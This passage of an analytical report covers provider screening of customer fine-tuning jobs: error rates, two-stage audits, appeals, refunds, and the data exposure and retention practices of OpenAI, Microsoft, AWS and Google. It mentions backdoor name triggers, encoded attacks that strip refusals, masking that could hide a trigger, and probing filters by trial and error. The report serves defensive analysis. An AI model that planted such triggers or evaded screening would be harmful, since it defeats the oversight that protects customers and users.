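Some of the auditor's false positives were reasonable. The Kashmiri model had lost some of its refusals, and Egler and colleagues note that someone could use the model trained on insecure code for teaching to obtain working exploits. They still counted high scores for these models as errors because they classified each model by the purpose of its training. But they told the auditor to rate how dangerous each model was, including whether its harmful replies were specific enough to cause real damage, so an accurate rating could still count as a false positive.

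The error rate therefore depends on what the provider is trying to achieve. Suppose 40 of the 100 honest models it flagged have lost some of their safeguards. About 5% of its flags are correct if the provider wants to catch malicious customers, but 43% (46 of 106) are correct if it wants to keep unsafe models out of use.

A provider could choose its response according to what a closer look reveals:

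| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The model is as safe as its base model | Release it and record the flag as an error |
| It refuses less often, but its harmful replies are useless | Release it with a warning to the customer |
| It gives useful harmful replies, and the purpose seems legitimate | Hold it, explain the problem and help repair it |
| The data and the model's behavior suggest a deliberate attack | Block it and investigate the account |

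### What customers report

Customers on OpenAI's developer forum describe many blocks that they consider wrong. These posts show what kinds of problems people have but not how common they are, because customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post and readers can't inspect the datasets.

Many of the complaints are about files that OpenAI rejected after its public moderation tool had flagged little or nothing in them. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer checked every line and the tool flagged hardly any. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the rest. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could train GPT-3.5 on a file that OpenAI rejected for GPT-4.1 and all the GPT-4o models. OpenAI may reasonably apply stricter rules to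 more capable models, but if it does, customers can't use the public tool to find out whether their data will pass.

Results also changed when the data hadn't. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a dataset that only taught a model to plan data analyses stopped passing, and OpenAI said the customer might need to wait a day or two after its fix before retrying. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two jobs at once with the same data, except that the standing instruction was labeled as coming from the "system" in one and the "developer" in the other. OpenAI blocked only one of the jobs. Lin (2025), a Microsoft customer, wrote in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* that Microsoft's check now flagged most images in files it had accepted a month earlier, apparently mistaking them for the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

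Some customers may be wrong about what the rules allow. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless pictures of industrial settings. After an OpenAI employee listed the images to check, the customer realized that some accidentally included human faces, which OpenAI didn't allow. One customer in the thread put the share of wrongly flagged images at about 0.5%, and another put it at almost 80%. The employee acknowledged that the moderation system sometimes blocks images incorrectly.

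Many of the blocked customers worked with sensitive material. OpenAI twice rejected jobs from an academic who studied political debate, and the second job used a public benchmark of political tweets. Another customer was building a therapy assistant. On Microsoft's service, Ayala couldn't delete the flagged lines because the organization's classifier needed them. An average error rate can hide this concentration. Suppose 2% of honest jobs involve sensitive material, and a check wrongly flags 30% of them but only 0.4% of the others. The overall false positive rate is about 1%, but nearly a third of the customers who work on moderation, politics or mental health can't train their models.

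Frequent customers are also more likely to be wrongly blocked at some point. If each job has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a company that runs 50 jobs a year has about a 40% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that year.

### Checking flagged jobs twice

A provider can run a cheap check on every job, carry out a full audit only on the jobs it flags, and block only those that fail both. If the cheap check has rates t₁ and f₁, the audit has rates t₂ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

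t = t₁t₂ and f = f₁f₂

Both rates fall, so the provider wrongly blocks fewer honest customers but also misses a few more harmful jobs. To limit the misses, the first threshold should be low. Suppose that the cheap check flags 90% of harmful jobs and 20% of honest ones, and that the audit has the agent's rates of 56.2% and 1%. For 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, the results are:

| Design | Full audits | Harmful jobs caught | Honest jobs blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
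|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of every job | 10,000 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| Two stages, independent errors | about 2,000 | 5.1 | 20 | 20% |
| Two stages, shared errors on honest jobs | about 2,000 | 5.1 | 100 | 5% |

In the last row, every honest model the audit would wrongly flag also fails the cheap check. The provider saves money but blocks as many honest customers as it would by auditing every model. This could happen if both stages flag the same offensive text in a moderation company's training file. It is less likely if the stages use different evidence, for example if the first checks the training data and the second compares the model's behavior with the base model's.

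Overlap also affects detection. The two stages together catch between 4.6 and 5.6 of the 10 harmful jobs on average, depending on which ones the first stage misses. They can never catch more than auditing every job would, because the first stage only selects jobs for the audit.

If a full audit cost $10 and the cheap check cost 10 cents, the provider would spend about $21,000 on the two stages, compared with $100,000 for auditing every job.

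The first stage helps by raising the share of harmful jobs among those that remain, though in this example only from 0.1% to 0.45%. A specific reason for suspicion can raise it much more. In one of the National Research Council's examples, 81% of the people flagged by a lie detector are guilty when the test is used on suspects with a 50% chance of guilt, but only 0.4% are when one person in 1,000 tested is guilty. A provider should therefore give an audit result more weight when it confirms a clear lead from the training file than when it comes from a routine check.

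Blocking a job that fails any one of several checks increases the share of honest jobs stopped. Five independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together stop about 4.9% of honest jobs. An unreliable signal, such as a model's description of its own behavior, which may be false, should therefore send a job to the next stage instead of blocking it.

In the example with independent errors, only about 25 jobs in 10,000 fail both stages, few enough for people to review. If reviewers cleared 90% of the honest jobs and 10% of the harmful ones, the provider would block about 4.6 harmful jobs and 2 honest ones. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends a similar approach for malicious commands, accepting more false positives and having analysts sort through them rather than risking missed attacks. That advice suits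 fine-tuning only if the review is quick, because customers can't use their models until it is finished.

### Explanations, appeals and refunds

A customer can't fix or contest a block without knowing the reason for it. The OpenAI employee who helped with the industrial images said the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was working to make them more specific. The employee reviewed the job, then offered to discuss the flagged examples privately. Other providers could do the same: give a general reason automatically, and the details only after a person has reviewed the case. This would help an honest customer without giving every attacker instant feedback.

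Without such help, customers experiment. Several people in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* found that only trial and error worked, and one split the file into pieces and submitted each one to find the problem. To the provider, this looks much like an attacker testing the filter. Limiting the number of rejected uploads would slow down the attacker but would also lock out these customers. Rejections could affect more than one job, since OpenAI warns that an entire organization can lose access after repeated policy violations. It would be fairer to count a rejection against a customer only after they have had a chance to appeal it.

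OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides describe ways to change the data and try again, but neither describes an appeal process. The customer with the therapy assistant couldn't find one either, according to *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*. The researcher who studied political debate asked OpenAI to approve the dataset as an exception and had no reply almost three weeks later.

An appeal should involve new evidence, because repeating the same automated audit may repeat the same mistake. The customer's account of the project can help a reviewer choose what to test, but it shouldn't decide the appeal, since a malicious customer can give a plausible explanation too. The provider could also use successful appeals to estimate its error rate, but the estimate would be too low. If it wrongly blocked 100 of 10,000 honest jobs, 30 customers appealed and 27 won, it would estimate an error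 rate of 0.27% when the true rate was 1%.

Microsoft doesn't charge for fine-tuning jobs that fail its safety checks. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for "harassment" although the data taught a programming language. OpenAI's support chatbot replied that OpenAI hadn't charged for the job because it had failed.

The rules for reinforcement fine-tuning were less clear. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* set a price of $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, excluding time spent on safety checks. In its example of a six-hour job, the customer paid $400 for four hours of training and nothing for the 50 minutes of safety checks. But the guide listed successful training as a reason to charge customers, and didn't explain whether they would be refunded if the finished model then failed the safety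 evaluation.

A refund also doesn't make up for lost time. If OpenAI wrongly rejects a customer's file in late December and takes three weeks to answer, the customer will miss the January 6 deadline for new fine-tuning jobs.

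## How much customer data does screening expose?

Screening can expose every customer's data to more of the provider's software and sometimes to its staff, whereas wrongful blocks affect a minority of honest customers. A training file may contain patients' records, legal advice or trade secrets. The provider has to hold this file anyway to train on it, but screening may also create records that remain after the training job ends.

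The finished model can also leak the data. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can repeat some of their training data and advises customers to filter out confidential material first. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this risk by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, then prompting each model with the text that came just before a planted value. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the values that appeared five times in the data and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced 7.7% of the values that appeared 20 times.

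Noor and colleagues had trained these models to output personal data, which probably made it easier to extract. The evidence from real hospital records is weaker. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries, a task that didn't require names. They then tested whether the models could complete the names of patients and other people, given the preceding text and the first letter. Llama 3.2 1B did so 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but both versions produced only 15 different names. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the number of completed names fell from 83 before fine-tuning to 48 after.

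A provider could reduce leaks with *differentially private* training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, it guarantees that

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, but the privacy guarantee does not imply this result. For a phone number that appears in 50 examples, the guarantee weakens to 50ε = 250, which makes it meaningless. The method also reduced Llama's accuracy on a three-way reasoning task from 79% to 47%. It protects the data only from people who use the model, because the provider still needs the original file for training.

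### What each check has to read

The table ranks the checks from least to most intrusive. The detection rates are for Egler and colleagues' auditing agent at a 1% false positive rate.

| Check | What it reads | What it can expose | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Account details | The customer's identity and stated purpose | Not tested |
| Comparison of weights | The base model and the fine-tuned model | The general subject of the training data | Not tested |
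| Questions to the model | Replies to the provider's own prompts | Any training data the model repeats | 1.4% with free questioning, 19.4% with the standard benchmark |
| Review of the dataset | Every example, or a sample | Everything in the examples it reads | 23.1% alone, 56.2% with all tools |
| Monitoring | Live prompts and replies | Data about the customer's own users, for as long as the model runs | Not tested |

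Monitoring ranks last because a customer can clean a training file before uploading it but can't control what its users will type.

Even a model's weights reveal something about its training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used only a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to search a large public collection for text similar to the fine-tuning data. A news classifier trained on the selected text was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and a benchmark of 88%. *WARP* (2026) uses a small model's weights to estimate the mixture of datasets it was trained on. Neither method recovers a private document, but a provider might learn from the weights that a company was training on merger contracts, and that fact could itself be secret.

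### Replacing a more intrusive check

A provider that never opened the training file would miss many of the attacks that Egler and colleagues' agent caught. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected about a third as many harmful models with only the standard benchmark as it did with every tool. The exact loss is uncertain because the team didn't test an agent that could run the benchmark and question the model freely but couldn't see the dataset.

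As a compromise, the provider could open the file only if the model failed the standard benchmark. At a 5% false positive rate, this would keep about 95% of honest customers' files closed. But the benchmark flagged only 29.4% of harmful models at that rate, so the provider could catch no more than that, however carefully it read the files it opened. The agent with every tool detected 60.1%.

Introspection adapters might give the provider another reason to open a customer's training file. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues tested on encoded attacks often revealed that a model had lost its refusals, without access to that file. However, only 7% to 28% of a model's individual answers were correct, and the false alarm rate for benign models is unknown.

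A provider can also let software read the whole file without showing it to staff. Egler and colleagues' agent works this way, but its instructions require a summary of concrete evidence, and that summary could quote a patient's record. The provider could keep the risk score and send the evidence only to the customer. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 contains at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, far too little to reproduce a record.

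Customers can reduce this exposure by removing personal details before they upload a file. OpenAI has released a model, Privacy Filter, that marks names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and other private details so that customers can mask them. With 1.5 billion parameters, it is small enough for many companies to run themselves. But it will miss some trade secrets, because a manufacturing method, for example, may contain none of these details.

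Masking can hide an attack if the provider reviews a masked copy but trains on the original. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a person's name, and a filter that replaced every name with the same label would have erased it from the reviewer's copy. Giving each name its own consistent label would preserve the pattern. If the customer masks the file before uploading it, the model trains on the masked text, so it can't learn the original name as a trigger from that file.

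### Microsoft's private evaluation

Microsoft designed its fine-tuning checks to retain little data. It runs them automatically in private workspaces dedicated to each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource. It doesn't store training data for the evaluation, and the only result it keeps is whether the customer may deploy the model.

This protects customers well, but it makes past decisions hard to revisit. Suppose researchers discover in March that a dataset sold online contains a trigger. Microsoft's evaluation record would show that a customer's model passed in January, but not whether the customer had trained on that dataset. Microsoft also couldn't search old evaluations for replies that looked harmless at the time but match the newly discovered attack.

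The evidence may still exist in the customer's own Azure resource, where Microsoft stores uploaded files and fine-tuned models until the customer deletes them. Microsoft could run a new test on both if the customer agreed. An honest company would probably want to know about the trigger, but a malicious one could have deleted the file as soon as training finished.

A provider could keep a little more information without keeping the data itself. It could record each model's score in each category and the version of the test used, so that it could later see which models had nearly failed and which had not been given a newer test. It could also store a short code computed from the text of each training example, called a *hash*. If a poisoned example later became public, the provider could compute its hash and look for a match.

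Hashes find only exact copies, so an attacker could avoid a match by changing one character. They also don't fully hide short, predictable text. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and see which ones match. Computing the hashes with a secret key would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the provider.

### Retention and human review

The four large providers differ in how long they keep training files and who may read flagged material:

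| Provider | Training files | Human review | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept until the customer deletes them; abuse logs last up to 30 days | May review flagged content in cases of severe risk, even from some exempt customers | Approved customers can keep their content out of abuse logs |
| Microsoft | Kept until the customer deletes them | Authorized employees may read flagged prompts and replies | Approved customers can opt out of human review and the storage it requires |
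| AWS | Not kept by Bedrock after the job | None by default; possible for flagged traffic to some models | Eligible customers can get zero retention for some models |
| Google | No period given in its abuse-monitoring terms | Authorized employees may read flagged prompts, which Google keeps for up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default; others can apply |

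The human-review terms from Microsoft, AWS and Google address prompts and replies, so a law firm may have to ask whether anyone will read its training file. All four companies restrict the use of customer data for training their own models. In *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promises not to train any AI model on customer data without permission. AWS goes further and says it uses fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning. Since Bedrock also checks some fine-tuning jobs against Anthropic's terms, AWS presumably counts screening as part of fine-tuning.

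An exemption from data retention may not cover fine-tuning. Under OpenAI's *zero data retention*, for example, the company doesn't store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. But fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files aren't eligible, so OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them, even if the organization has zero retention for other work. Customers leaving OpenAI's fine-tuning service should therefore delete their old files.

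Microsoft's reviewers use secured computers to look up individual flagged requests, and a manager must first approve their temporary access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Customers who have turned off this storage can confirm it in their Azure settings.

On Bedrock, AWS staff have no access to customers' content by default, but AWS may have people review flagged traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Some large customers are exempt from data retention for these models until December 31, 2026. Google Cloud logs all prompts and replies for the models it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and Mythos, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Customers may not be able to opt out.

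Customers can also encrypt a custom Bedrock model with their own key. If they revoke AWS's access to the key, Bedrock can no longer open the model, so AWS can't retest it. AWS also can't run the model for anyone, so a retest could wait until the customer restores access.

### Confidentiality or inspection

Some customers have a professional duty to keep information secret. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns them that abuse-monitoring logs may contain their content and that human moderators may read it. Deleting the data later doesn't help a client whose secret a reviewer has already read. Stored copies could also be stolen, and most would come from honest customers.

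Providers argue that they can't detect some attacks without comparing many requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required some organizations that previously had zero data retention to accept 30-day retention on its most capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential for catching attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone asking about a company's software weaknesses in one conversation and about remote access in another.

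Automated inspection is easier to justify for training files than for traffic, because the provider already has the file and Egler and colleagues' agent did much better when it could read the file. Keeping the file for months or showing it to staff is harder to justify, since the agent needed neither. A provider that wants to compare new files with those from banned accounts has to keep some data, but it could do so only for accounts it has already found abusive.

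### Screening without human readers

OpenAI addresses this dispute with a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal.

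OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026, and its data guide now lists it as an option. The guide's options don't cover fine-tuning jobs, but a similar design could, with auditing software that reads the training file, questions the model and returns a verdict to the provider. The provider couldn't discover a wrong verdict without the customer's help. It also shouldn't treat a refusal to share the file as a sign of guilt, because a hospital or law firm may have no right to share it.

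A provider can also limit what staff see by showing them summaries that cover many users. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which Claude summarizes conversations without identifying details, groups similar ones and describes each group. To protect individuals, Clio drops groups below a minimum size. A provider could use this method to learn which kinds of legitimate jobs its filter often blocks. It would be a poor way to find a single malicious customer, because the minimum group size removes rare cases.

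Secure hardware could protect the data while the provider's software reads it. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. For a fine-tuning job, this could work as follows:

1. The customer uploads an encrypted file.
2. The processor proves that it is running the agreed training and screening program.
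3. The customer's system releases the key to that program.
4. The program trains and tests the model, and gives the provider only the verdict.

The hardware is already on sale, but no large provider appears to screen fine-tuning jobs this way. The customer would have to trust the screening program or inspect it, but publishing it would help attackers practice evading it. An independent auditor could inspect it privately instead. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from such processors.

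### Data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer is usually the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data. The fine-tuning provider is usually its *processor*, which may handle the data only on the customer's documented instructions. A contract can make screening part of those instructions by describing it. If the provider decided on its own to keep customers' files and build a better detector from them, it would probably become a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis. Health data also requires a specific justification.

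In the US, a hospital generally needs a contract called a *business associate agreement* before a provider handles identifiable health records on its behalf. The agreement may not cover every service the provider sells. OpenAI's, for instance, covers only eligible parts of its API. Before uploading anything, a hospital should therefore get written confirmation that its agreement covers the training file, the fine-tuned model and any audit transcripts.
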